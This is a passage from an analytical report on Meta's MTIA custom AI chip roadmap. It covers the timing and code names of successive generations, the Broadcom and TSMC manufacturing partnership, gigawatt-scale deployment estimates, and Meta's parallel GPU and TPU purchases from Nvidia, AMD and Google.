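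The overlap also leaves little time to learn from mistakes. Meta received the first samples of MTIA 450 on September 1 and expected to finish designing MTIA 500 around the middle of October, leaving about six weeks for the first results from MTIA 450 to influence the design of MTIA 500. Experience with MTIA 400 in data centres would come too late to influence either design.

Meta found the deadlock and the memory errors in MTIA 200 by examining many servers, and could deal with both without new silicon. A fault that firmware couldn't fix would be worse on the current schedule, because the next two chips might already contain it.

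### Which chip is Iris?

In July, *Exclusive-Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026) reported from an internal memo that Meta planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris in September, as part of a wider plan to double its computing capacity in 2027. According to the memo, testing had taken only six weeks and had found no major issues. Meta declined to comment.

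Reuters identified Iris as one of the four chips announced in March but did not give its technical name. It must be MTIA 400, because MTIA 300 was already in production by March, and the September reports identify MTIA 450 as Arke and MTIA 500 as Astrid. AI Productivity's *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* also names MTIA 400 as Iris. The site is not a strong source by itself, but its names for MTIA 450 and 500 match those in the September reports.

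Sources number the generations differently. The September reports call MTIA 450 Meta's third-generation chip, apparently counting from MTIA 300. Meta's engineers call MTIA 300 the third generation because they include MTIA 100 and 200.

Meta presumably ran the six weeks of tests before March 11, when it said it had finished testing MTIA 400 in its labs. If so, the planned start of manufacturing was almost six months after those tests ended. Neither Meta's March post nor the Reuters story explains the gap. The new rack may have needed more work, or Meta may have had to wait for factory capacity or memory.

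Memory was scarce, and designing chips quickly is of little use if the HBM they need is not available. According to the memo, Meta had secured memory chips from Samsung, flash storage from Sandisk and fibre-optic equipment from Sumitomo Electric under multi-year contracts. These agreements were for Meta's computing infrastructure in general, and Paul and colleagues do not say how much of Samsung's memory, if any, would go into MTIA chips.

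### Where the chips stand

The start of MTIA 400 production in September remains unconfirmed. The July story describes a plan. ServeTheHome's account of Meta's August Hot Chips talk on the chip's design and performance gives no production date, and the September reports focus on the two later chips.

Some indirect evidence suggests that MTIA 400 was going ahead. Yee Jiun Song said in September that Meta had committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months. MTIA 450 would be available for only part of that period, so Meta presumably expected to install many MTIA 400 chips, perhaps with more of the older MTIA 300.

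Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027*, relayed a Bloomberg report that TSMC had delivered 12 MTIA 450 chips on September 1. In early tests, the chips performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. Engineers immediately used them to run models from Meta and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

This is a good start for a new chip. Running several models right away suggests that the main parts work together and that the software was ready before the hardware arrived. The 2% to 3% figure, however, compares the chip with Meta's own predictions, not with a GPU. Twelve samples can't show how many usable chips TSMC will get from each wafer, or how often the chips will fail in a data centre. Song said the tests had found no obvious design flaws but that several months of debugging and optimisation remained, while TSMC was still increasing its output.

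| Chip | Code name | Meta's schedule in March 2026 | Latest reported stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Not reported | Already in production | Training recommendation models | Meta |
| MTIA 400 | Iris | On the path to data centres | Manufacturing planned from September 2026, start unconfirmed | Paul and colleagues |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | Mass deployment in early 2027 | First samples tested in September 2026, data centres in the first half of 2027 | Abdullahi, 杨 |
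| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Mass deployment in 2027 | Design due for completion around October 2026, data centres by the end of 2027 | 杨 |

The dates given later are compatible with those from March, but at the slow end. For MTIA 450, "early 2027" has become the first half of 2027, and for MTIA 500, "2027" has become the end of that year. Meta said in March that it had already deployed all four chips or would do so in 2026 or 2027. Cherney reported that the rollout of the last three, of which MTIA 400 is the first, would begin in 2026. If manufacturing only started in September, four months of that year remained. Advanced chips usually spend several months in the factory and in packaging, so large numbers of MTIA 400 may not have reached data centres much before the end of the year.

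### How close this comes to six months

Meta has not published exact deployment dates, so the intervals between its chips are approximate. Those involving MTIA 450 and 500 are still plans.

| Step | Interval | Dates used |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 to 200 | 11 months | Public presentations in May 2023 and April 2024 |
| MTIA 200 to 300 | Up to about two years | In service by April 2024 and by March 2026 |
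| MTIA 300 to 400 | At least six months | In service by March 2026, manufacturing planned from September |
| MTIA 400 to 450 | At most about nine months | Manufacturing from September 2026, data centres by June 2027 |
| MTIA 450 to 500 | About six to twelve months | First half of 2027, end of 2027 |

Three new chips in the 21 months from March 2026 to the end of 2027 would average one every seven months. The actual average would be somewhat longer, because MTIA 300 entered production before March, on an unpublished date. That is still close to Meta's "roughly every six months" and much faster than its earlier pace. But as of December 2026, Meta had yet to show that it could put two successive chips into data centres six months apart.

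Older trade reports suggest that the short gap between Iris and Arke may be partly accidental. According to a 2025 report reposted by LunarCrush, Meta had scheduled Iris for mass production at the end of 2025. Arke was not on the original roadmap, and Meta later added it for the first half of 2027. On those dates, the two chips would have been 12 to 18 months apart. If Iris slipped to September 2026, that delay of about nine months would explain much of why the planned gap is now so short.

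The evidence for that slip is weak. The end of 2025 would also fit MTIA 300, which was in production by March, so the trade report may have named the wrong chip. The report also predicted that Taiwan's MediaTek would win the order for Arke, whereas Abdullahi names Broadcom as Meta's design partner. However, its date for Arke matches the one Meta gave more than a year later.

### Olympus and the chip for training

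Meta originally planned to release Olympus after Iris. In July 2025, TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Meta had delayed Olympus from the last quarter of 2027 to the first half of 2028 to redesign it to compete directly with Nvidia's Rubin. The same report mentioned a new chip called "ARC", probably Arke, for inference and post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. According to Tech Brew, The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had scrapped Olympus after several development problems.

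In September, Song said a main reason was the higher cost of a combined training and inference chip. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) gave a more technical explanation in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, writing that the design of the package and the wider system was too ambitious and that the software was far from ready.

The two explanations can both be true, since a difficult design is usually an expensive one, but they have different implications for Meta's abilities. Song describes a chip that Meta decided it didn't need, while Ma and colleagues describe one it was struggling to build. The Information's report supports the second account, and so does Cherney, who wrote in March that Meta had long struggled to make a chip for training generative models. Song's point about cost still makes sense for a company that expects most of its growth to be in inference.

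Olympus would also have broken with the approach that makes the six-month schedule possible. It was meant to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta bought in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion, according to Ma and colleagues. Rivos's cores work more like those of an Nvidia GPU than MTIA's processing elements do, so Meta would have had to introduce new cores, a new package and a lot of new software at once. Instead, Meta is keeping its current architecture through a later chip, MTIA 600.

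Before dropping Olympus, Meta had reportedly cancelled another MTIA plan, a large rollout of its first inference chip, in 2022. Paul and colleagues wrote in July that the in-house effort had "floundered" since its launch more than five years earlier. They saw the quick tests of Iris as a sign that this was changing.

Ma and colleagues are much more critical, arguing that Meta changes its hardware plans so often that suppliers have lost faith in it and some now give priority to designs from Amazon or Google. They also report that some of Meta's chip engineers have left since the start of 2026 for start-ups, Arm and Nvidia, and that Meta laid off about 30% of the engineers who had come from Rivos. Their article relies partly on former employees, who may have grievances, and much of it concerns GPU servers rather than MTIA. Still, a company with four chips in progress depends heavily on experienced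 engineers and on suppliers willing to reserve capacity for it.

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on March 4, weeks after the reported cancellation, that the company still planned to develop processors for training future AI models. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) quoted her as saying that Meta had started with recommendation models because "some of our workloads really are very customized to us". A week later, Meta wrote that its four new chips would lay the groundwork for generative AI training.

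Song said in September that Meta had a very solid roadmap and expected to keep building chips that could compete with its suppliers' products. After Astrid, Meta intends to concentrate on speed and throughput, possibly using fibre-optic connections. Ma and colleagues report that it has also started a project called Phoebe to use the Rivos technology, and plans to send the finished design to the factory in 2028. If Phoebe then took as long to reach data centres as Meta expects MTIA 500 to take, it would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. Some people at Meta reportedly think the company may cancel Phoebe too.

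## What Broadcom, TSMC and other partners contribute

Meta designs its chips with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures them, so Meta's release schedule depends on both companies and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

### How a custom chip is made

The customer usually starts with the architecture, which specifies the blocks the chip needs, how fast each should be and how they exchange data. Engineers then describe the blocks in a hardware description language, which resembles program code, and simulate them.

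In physical design, engineers use software to place billions of transistors and route the wires between them. At MTIA 200's clock speed of 1.35 GHz, a signal has about 0.74 nanoseconds to pass through each stage of the logic, and the chip can compute a wrong result if the signal arrives late. Shortening one wire often means lengthening another, so engineers revise the layout many times before tape-out, when they send it to the factory.

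The design partner supplies some blocks ready-made, particularly the circuits that move data on and off a chiplet. An 800-gigabit network interface, like those on MTIA 300, typically splits its traffic across eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second. MTIA 400's eight memory stacks have 8,192 data lines in total, each carrying about nine gigabits per second. These circuits are partly analogue, so engineers have to adapt and retest them for every new manufacturing process. Broadcom can spread the cost of that work over several customers, while Meta would have to bear all of it if it designed the circuits itself.

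TSMC, the foundry for MTIA, prints the layout onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Each wafer has room for about 135 chips the size of MTIA 200 and spends months in the factory. In the last stage, packaging, technicians mount the chiplets and the HBM stacks on a base with very fine wiring. One faulty chiplet can ruin a package full of expensive memory, so chipmakers test the chiplets before mounting them.

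### Who does what for MTIA

In its April statement on the partnership, Meta (2026) said that Broadcom would work with it "across chip design, advanced packaging, and networking". The work builds on Broadcom's XPU platform, a technology for creating custom accelerators. "Chip design" could mean laying out logic that Meta has already finished, or designing whole chiplets.

Meta's contribution is easiest to see in the compute section and the software. Its engineers have published detailed accounts of the processing elements and message engines, and they write the firmware and compiler.

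Ma and colleagues write that buying the start-up Rivos enabled Meta to manage the manufacturing and testing of its chips without a partner like Broadcom, an arrangement the industry calls customer-owned tooling. So Broadcom has presumably managed these steps for MTIA, and Meta may be buying finished chips from Broadcom rather than wafers from TSMC.

| Step | What is known for MTIA | What is undisclosed |
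|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Meta designs the processing elements and decides which workloads each chip is for | How far Broadcom shapes the rest of the chip |
| Physical design | Broadcom works on chip design | How the two companies divide the layout work |
| Ready-made blocks | Broadcom's XPU platform is the basis | Which links and memory interfaces come from Broadcom |
| Wafers | TSMC makes them | Which generation uses the 2-nanometre process |
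| Packaging | Broadcom works on it | Which company assembles the packages |
| Testing | Meta tests samples in its laboratories | Who tests chips in mass production |
| Racks and software | Meta designs the racks and writes the software | Broadcom's share of the network design |

### The agreement of April 14, 2026

Meta and Broadcom announced that they would develop several generations of MTIA together. The expanded deal runs until 2029, according to Reuters' *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026). Broadcom will also supply Ethernet technology to connect Meta's AI clusters. MTIA uses Ethernet within and between racks.

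The agreement includes a commitment of more than one gigawatt, which Meta called the first phase of a rollout of several gigawatts. Meta didn't publish a price or say how large the later phases would be. A person familiar with the arrangement described the rollout as worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026).

### Which chip uses the 2-nanometre process?

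Broadcom said the chips will be the first AI silicon made with a 2-nanometre process, according to TechSpot. Meta's own statement did not include this claim. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) reported it more narrowly, as the first "custom AI silicon" made with the process. The term "2-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, not the size of any part. TSMC's version uses a new type of transistor in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides.

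The word "custom" matters because AMD's MI450, a GPU for the open market, also uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, as Tom's Hardware reported. In October, *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026) put Microsoft's in-house chip ahead in adopting the process. If that chip enters production before Meta's, MTIA will not be the first custom chip to use the process either.

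The companies have not said which MTIA generation they meant. It can't be MTIA 300, whose chiplets use 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. MTIA 400 is also unlikely, because Meta had finished testing it in the laboratory by March 2026, only a few months after TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres.

In July 2025, TBPN Digest reported that Meta was planning "Arc", probably MTIA 450, for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. This is the only direct hint about which chip might use that process, but it is second-hand and dates from early in the project, so the plan may have changed.

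Meta's specifications make MTIA 500 a slightly better candidate for the newer process than MTIA 450. A newer process normally lets a chip do more work per watt, and peak BF16 compute per watt is the same for MTIA 400 and MTIA 450 but about 18% higher for MTIA 500. MTIA 500 also has smaller compute chiplets, which help when a new process still produces many defects. This is weak evidence, because the power figures include memory and networking. MTIA 450 is still possible, and so is a later chip, since the agreement runs until 2029.

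### How many chips make a gigawatt?

The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on how much each chip uses and how much goes to other equipment. The estimates below use each module's thermal design power, which ranges from 1,200 watts for MTIA 400 to 1,700 watts for MTIA 500 in Zuhair's copy of Meta's table.

The upper estimates below come from dividing the gigawatt by these figures, assuming that it covers only the accelerators. The lower estimates assume that it covers the whole data centre and that a third of the power goes to host processors, switches, cooling and losses. The one-third share does not come from Meta.

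| If every chip were | Accelerators only | Whole data centre | Racks of 72 in the whole-data-centre case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | 833,000 | 556,000 | 7,700 |
| MTIA 450 | 714,000 | 476,000 | 6,600 |
| MTIA 500 | 588,000 | 392,000 | 5,400 |

Half a million chips is a reasonable rough estimate, but it could be too low if Meta plans for actual power use rather than the thermal limit. MTIA 200 typically draws 65 watts against a limit of 85, and at the same ratio a gigawatt would support about 30% more chips.

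According to Reuters, one gigawatt is about the average power use of 750,000 American homes, or 1.3 kilowatts each. An MTIA 450 running at its 1,400-watt limit would therefore use about as much electricity as one home.

The commitment is much larger than Meta's earlier deployments of its own chips. Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of them by March 2026, but even a million MTIA 200 chips would have a combined power limit of only about 90 megawatts.

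In September, Yee Jiun Song said Meta would deploy a gigawatt within 12 months. This may be the same gigawatt as the April commitment. If so, Meta will have to install most of it before MTIA 500 arrives, and much of it would be MTIA 400, which probably doesn't use the 2-nanometre process.

### Hock Tan's two roles

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had been on Meta's board for two years when the companies announced the deal. They said he would leave the board when his term expired at Meta's annual meeting and become an adviser on Meta's custom chips. Meta gave the scale of the partnership as the reason.

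As a Meta director, Tan had to act in the interest of Meta's shareholders while also running Broadcom, which was negotiating a multibillion-dollar contract with Meta. Leaving the board removes this formal conflict, but a commercial one remains because Tan will advise Meta on a roadmap from which Broadcom earns money. But he also knows what Broadcom can build and when, which is useful to Meta as it plans several chip generations at once.

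Tan had defended the programme publicly before the deal, after a February report that Meta had scrapped Olympus raised doubts about its custom chips. Analysts at Wedbush, an investment firm, took the decision as a sign of how expensive and risky such chips are. AllMind AI's *Meta's reported AI chip pullback seen bolstering Nvidia and AMD* summarised their note, which described the effect on Broadcom as ambiguous. If Meta used Google's chips instead, Broadcom might lose design work but sell more networking equipment.

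On March 4, Tan told investors that "the MTIA roadmap is alive and well", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He said the chips were shipping and that Meta was aiming for several gigawatts. According to Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*, he presented this as a correction of recent analyst reports.

Tan had an interest in reassuring investors, but he knew more about Meta's plans than the analysts did. He was right that the programme as a whole had not stalled. Meta announced its four chips a week later and signed the larger contract in April, and Broadcom kept the inference chips. The report that Meta had dropped Olympus, its most ambitious training chip, was also right, as Song confirmed in September.

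### Other possible partners

Several reports link Meta with other chip companies, but most don't specify what those companies would do. In July 2026, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cited industry sources who said that Qualcomm and Broadcom were likely to remain key partners, that Arm was also involved, and that MediaTek was the clear partner among Taiwanese design houses. The sources were talking about Meta's cloud AI chips in general, so some of this work may not involve MTIA.

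| Company | What reports say | Status for MTIA |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek | Favoured for the "Arc" design contract in 2025, called a clear partner in 2026 | Unconfirmed, and Broadcom is the design partner named for MTIA 450 |
| Qualcomm | Expected to remain a key partner | Role unknown |
| Arm | Involved in Meta's cloud chips | Role unknown |
| Samsung's design division | Custom chip project suspended at Meta's request | Unconfirmed, chip not identified |
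| Samsung's foundry | In talks on a custom chip project worth about $6.5 billion | Unconfirmed, chip not identified |

Arm licenses processor designs, but MTIA's processing elements use the rival RISC-V standard. If Arm contributes, it is more likely to work on the host processors than on the processing elements.

In June, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026) cited Korean media reports that a project with System LSI, Samsung's chip design division, had been suspended. A month later, *繼Anthropic後、Meta傳也洽三星合作ASIC 再添2奈米AI晶片大客戶* (DIGITIMES, 2026) relayed a rumour that Meta was working with Samsung's foundry to design and produce a next-generation chip. The reports seem to conflict, but Meta could have ended one project and started another, or both reports could describe different stages of the same negotiations. A deal with the foundry would matter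 more for Meta's independence than one with System LSI, because it would give Meta a manufacturer besides TSMC.

Meta has also tried to bring more of the work in-house by buying Rivos, whose technology it was already licensing for a future chip. Ma and colleagues report that Meta wanted only the accelerator and GPU team, but Rivos's founders insisted on selling the whole company. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built a team to manage its own manufacturing for perhaps $100 million a year or more. At $100 million a year, the purchase price of more than $2.5 billion would have funded that team for at least 25 years. This comparison leaves out the value of Rivos's processor technology, although Meta has not yet used it in a finished chip.

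### Exchanging one dependence for another

With its own chips, Meta can decide how much memory bandwidth or arithmetic it pays for, and it has an alternative when it negotiates with Nvidia and AMD. But it becomes more dependent on Broadcom. Another design partner would have different ready-made blocks, so Meta would have to redo much of the physical design to switch. That would be hard to do while releasing a new chip every six months. Broadcom also works for Google and OpenAI, so Meta has to compete with them for Broadcom's engineers.

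Meta already depended on Broadcom for its Nvidia GPU servers. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta added four Broadcom switches to each H100 server, partly to make room for network cards from companies other than Nvidia. They say Meta kept using Nvidia's networking equipment anyway and ended up relying more on Broadcom.

Using MTIA does little to reduce Meta's reliance on TSMC, which also makes AMD's MI450 and Nvidia's Rubin. An interruption at TSMC's factories in Taiwan could stop deliveries of both MTIA chips and those GPUs. Even without an interruption, Meta's chips compete with the GPUs for production capacity.

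Memory is a similar problem. A gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips, 556,000 at the lower estimate, would need about 4.4 million HBM stacks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes, and they also supply Nvidia and AMD. Meta's long-term memory contracts have to serve its whole computing expansion. In *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts*, Wang (2026) expected that expansion to reach 14 gigawatts in 2027.

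The first MTIA commitment is only about 7% of that total. Meta plans to double its capacity, which would mean adding about seven gigawatts. MTIA might supply a seventh of that addition, so Meta would still need other companies' accelerators for most of it.

Those GPU purchases also limit Broadcom's power over Meta. Many of Meta's models run on both GPUs and MTIA, so if a new chip is late or too expensive, Meta can buy more GPUs for those models. But GPUs are in short supply, and Meta would have to pay the prices it developed MTIA to avoid.

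## What Meta still buys from Nvidia, AMD and others

In February 2026, a few weeks before announcing the four new MTIA chips, Meta signed large agreements with Nvidia and AMD, whose GPUs it was already using. It also uses Google's AI chips and is negotiating to rent many more of them.

### The Nvidia agreement

Meta announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia on February 17 but gave neither a price nor a number of chips (Meta, 2026). It said the hardware would support AI training, inference and its core business, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build clusters with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Meta also adopted Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, as well as security technology that protects WhatsApp users' data while AI features process it.

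According to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for 'Millions' of Chips* (2026), Meta agreed to deploy millions of Nvidia processors over the next few years, including the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Meta will also run Nvidia's Grace CPUs in standalone computers for the first time. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) described the order as millions of Vera Rubin GPUs plus a similar number of Grace CPUs, but Bloomberg did not specify how many of the millions are GPUs.

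Even if the order included only a million GPUs, each with the 1,000-watt limit of a standard B200, those GPUs alone would need a gigawatt, about as much as Meta's first commitment to MTIA.

### The AMD agreement

AMD (2026) announced on February 24 that Meta would deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD Instinct GPUs, spanning several generations. For the first gigawatt, AMD is making a custom GPU based on its MI450 design. Meta will install these GPUs with AMD's "Venice" CPUs in Helios racks, which the two companies developed together. AMD planned to begin shipping in the second half of 2026.

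AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the deal's value at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). That implies at least $60 billion if Meta buys all six gigawatts over the five years Bloomberg reported. Fortune (2026) put the maximum at $100 billion.

Meta's binding commitment to buy covers only the first gigawatt, though, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

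To encourage Meta to buy the rest, AMD gave it a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. Meta earns the shares in portions, the first when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of GPUs and the last when Meta has bought six. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, rising to $600 for the last portion, and Meta must meet technical and commercial conditions that AMD blacked out in the filing.

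Meta and AMD agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes, and it works much like one. At $600 a share, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, nearly as much as the highest estimate for the whole purchase. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because the new shares would reduce their stake.

The full discount is a best case, because Meta would have to buy about 1.3 gigawatts of AMD chips a year from mid-2026 to earn it before the warrant expires in February 2031. The warrant also gives Meta a reason not to move too much work to MTIA. If that reduced its AMD purchases below the next milestone, Meta would lose shares that might be worth billions of dollars.

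### Google's chips and rented capacity

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In August 2025, Reuters reported a six-year cloud agreement between Google and Meta worth more than $10 billion, and in April 2026, Bloomberg reported a multibillion-dollar agreement for TPUs. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites both reports.

By October, Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The headline suggests that some of the chips are in Meta's own data centers, whereas the April agreement was for access through Google's cloud. Meta runs them with a new version of SGLang, an inference program similar to vLLM, that lets most PyTorch models run on TPUs without being rewritten. Meta's choice of PyTorch, which makes it easier to move models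 to MTIA, now also makes Google's chips easier to use.

On December 2, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to two more agreements, each worth tens of billions of dollars. One would give Meta about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to rent out in 2027. Crux is a joint venture of the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other would be with Google Cloud. The terms could still change. Faisal says the Crux lease would last five years, while 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) mentions a five-year term in connection with Google Cloud.

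Renting can be quicker than building, and delays to data centres across the United States are holding back AI companies. Yet Meta has also considered selling computing capacity to others. 财联社 reports that Zuckerberg denied having a surplus and said demand is so strong that renting capacity out is more profitable.

| Source of chips | Amount | How firm it is | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "Millions" of processors | Agreement announced, volume from press reports | Next few years |
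| AMD | Up to 6 GW | 1 GW binding | About five years from the second half of 2026 |
| Google Cloud, August 2025 | More than $10 billion | Reported as agreed | Six years |
| Google Cloud, April 2026 | Billions of dollars | Reported as signed | Several years |
| Google Cloud, December 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation | Unclear |
| Crux AI | 375 MW | Under negotiation | Probably five years |
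| MTIA, for comparison | More than 1 GW | Committed as a first phase | Within 12 months of September 2026, if Song meant the same gigawatt |

Meta has made firm commitments of about one gigawatt each to the AMD agreement and the MTIA programme. The AMD agreement looks much larger in headlines because they cite six gigawatts.

### Which chips do which work

Meta has described only in general terms how it divides work among different chips, and it has not published how much of each kind of work runs on each. In its statement on the AMD agreement, Meta (2026) called its strategy a "portfolio approach" that combines hardware from several partners with MTIA.

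| Work | Bought or rented chips | Meta's own chips | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training large generative models | Nvidia GPUs for the Muse models, AMD GPUs in clusters of more than 2,000 | None | That AMD's share is still small |
| Training recommendation models | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | MTIA 300 | How Meta chooses between them |
| Recommendation inference | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | MTIA 200 | That the simpler models suit MTIA best |
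| Generative inference | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs | MTIA 400, 450 and 500, as they arrive | That the TPUs run language models |

The last point is inferred from the software, since SGLang is mainly a program for running language models. AMD's role in inference is better documented. Meta began using AMD's MI300X for inference in 2024 and has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs, according to Zhang and colleagues. Models that can run on AMD's chips make up more than 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. This figure measures compatibility, so AMD's share of the work may be much lower.

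Zuckerberg said the February agreement with AMD would provide "efficient inference compute". Meta designed MTIA 450 and 500 for inference too, so in 2027 it will probably be able to run many of the same models on either AMD GPUs or its own chips.

### AMD's GPUs on MTIA 300's workload

AMD's GPUs also compete with MTIA 300 for training recommendation models. In October, Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten of Meta's production models. For each model, they used the same number of GPUs and the same batch size, and measured the number of training examples processed per second.

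| Model | GPUs | Parameters | MI350X speed relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 million | 82% |
| B | 8 | 100 billion | 114% |
| C | 64 | 200 billion | 121% |
| D | 64 | 300 billion | 98% |
| E | 64 | 300 billion | 94% |
| F | 128 | 3.6 trillion | 92% |
| G | 64 | 30 billion | 92% |
| H | 64 | 500 billion | 96% |
| I | 80 | 1.9 trillion | 102% |
| J | 24 | 20 billion | 130% |

The geometric mean, which suits averages of ratios, is 101.2%. The MI350X was slower on six of the ten models, but its large leads on models B, C and J offset this. Model A did worst mainly because it uses TF32, a number format that the MI350X can only emulate with three BF16 multiplications.

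Equal batch sizes also put the MI350X at a disadvantage, because it has 60% more memory than the B200 and can handle larger batches. With larger batches, its relative speed rose from 98% to 102% on model D, from 94% to 110% on model E and from 92% to 95% on model F. Using these three results in the table would raise the average to about 103.5%.

This took a lot of work because engineers had optimised Meta's models for Nvidia's chips for years, and simply converting the code left much of AMD's hardware underused. Larger batches, better placement of the embedding tables and faster kernels made one model that ranks posts train 1.5 times as fast as its first converted version. AMD's communication software started out half as fast as Nvidia's, and the engineers narrowed the gap to 10–15%. The rate of failed training runs on AMD's GPUs has more than halved from its peak but is still slightly higher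 than on Meta's Nvidia GPUs.

The comparison applies to the way Meta runs these GPUs. Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts instead of its usual 1,000 so that it can cool the chip with air, and runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts. At these limits, the B200 does about 32% more work per watt.

Meta nevertheless prefers the MI350X on cost. Zhang and colleagues argue that buying the hardware accounts for most of the total cost of ownership and electricity for little, so the GPU with the lower purchase price costs less overall even though it uses more power. They publish no prices, so outsiders can't check the size of the saving, and AMD employees helped write the paper. The argument is also weaker if Meta is short of power. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can run fewer of the less efficient GPUs, and the price of electricity doesn't include the value of the lost computing.

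Zhang and colleagues did not test MTIA 300 alongside the two GPUs, but its specifications show where it could compete.

| | MTIA 300 | Nvidia B200 at Meta | AMD MI350X at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 compute (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 180 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one way (GB/s) | Up to 1,000 | 900 | 538 |
| Power limit (W) | 800 | 750 | 1,000 |

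MTIA 300 has about a quarter of either GPU's peak compute and three-quarters of its memory bandwidth. It is strongest in communication, with almost twice the MI350X's scale-up bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues say MTIA 300 has more memory than Meta's established GPU, and that Meta uses it to train with larger batches on fewer chips. The MI350X offers the same advantage, with a third more memory than MTIA 300.

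Meta's presenters said at Hot Chips that MTIA 300 roughly matched an unnamed GPU in training recommendation models. If they meant the B200, MTIA 300 is about as fast as both GPUs in the table, and Meta would choose between the three on cost. If they meant an older GPU such as the H100, MTIA 300 is probably slower than both and would have to be considerably cheaper to be worth using.

Some of the AMD work has also helped MTIA. When thousands of parallel threads update the same total in memory, they have to wait for one another. Meta's AI agents learned to rewrite AMD kernels with this problem so that the threads first add up their results in small groups. The same change made similar kernels on MTIA about 10 times as fast, and up to 65 times.

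### A custom AMD chip for recommendations

In July, *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Meta would use a special version of AMD's next GPU for recommendation systems, with a third of the MI455X's memory. Shilov wrote that this could make the chip much cheaper but less versatile, which is the same trade-off Meta makes with MTIA.

The custom chip's small memory is surprising because Zhang and colleagues showed how much extra memory helps in training. Storing the 2 TB HSTU ranking model would take seven MI350X GPUs or 14 of the custom chips, not counting the memory needed for the calculation itself. The chip may be meant for inference, or for models with smaller tables. The HBM shortage could also explain the small memory, since AMD could make three of these chips with the memory used in one MI455X.

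This may be the custom MI450-based GPU that AMD announced in February, but neither company has confirmed that. If the report is right, Meta will have a second chip tailored to its recommendation models without having to design it.

### MTIA's share of 14 gigawatts

MTIA's first gigawatt is about 7% of the 14 gigawatts Wang expected Meta to reach in 2027, or a seventh of the seven gigawatts it would be adding.

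These percentages assume that MTIA's gigawatt covers the whole data centre. If it covers only the accelerators, the chips would need 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, assuming other equipment takes a third of the total power, as in the earlier estimate of chip numbers.

| What MTIA's gigawatt includes | Share of all 14 GW | Share of the 7 GW added |
|---|---|---|
| The whole data centre | 7% | 14% |
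| Accelerators only | 11% | 21% |

The 14 gigawatts may also include ordinary servers that store photos or deliver web pages. If so, MTIA's share of Meta's AI computing would be higher than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out the MTIA chips that Meta had already installed and any later phases of the Broadcom agreement that begin before the end of 2027.

Power is also an imperfect measure of how much work the chips can do. A gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips running at their power limit would have 28% less memory bandwidth than a gigawatt of B200 GPUs running at Meta's 750 watts, while a gigawatt of MTIA 450 chips at their limit would have 23% more. MTIA's share of the tokens Meta generates could therefore differ a good deal from its share of the electricity.

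The first gigawatt each of MTIA and AMD chips, plus the 375 megawatts from Crux, total about 2.4 gigawatts. That would be a third of the planned addition if Meta received all of it in time and counted rented chips towards the total. Nvidia's GPUs presumably make up much of the rest.

### Replacement or supplement?

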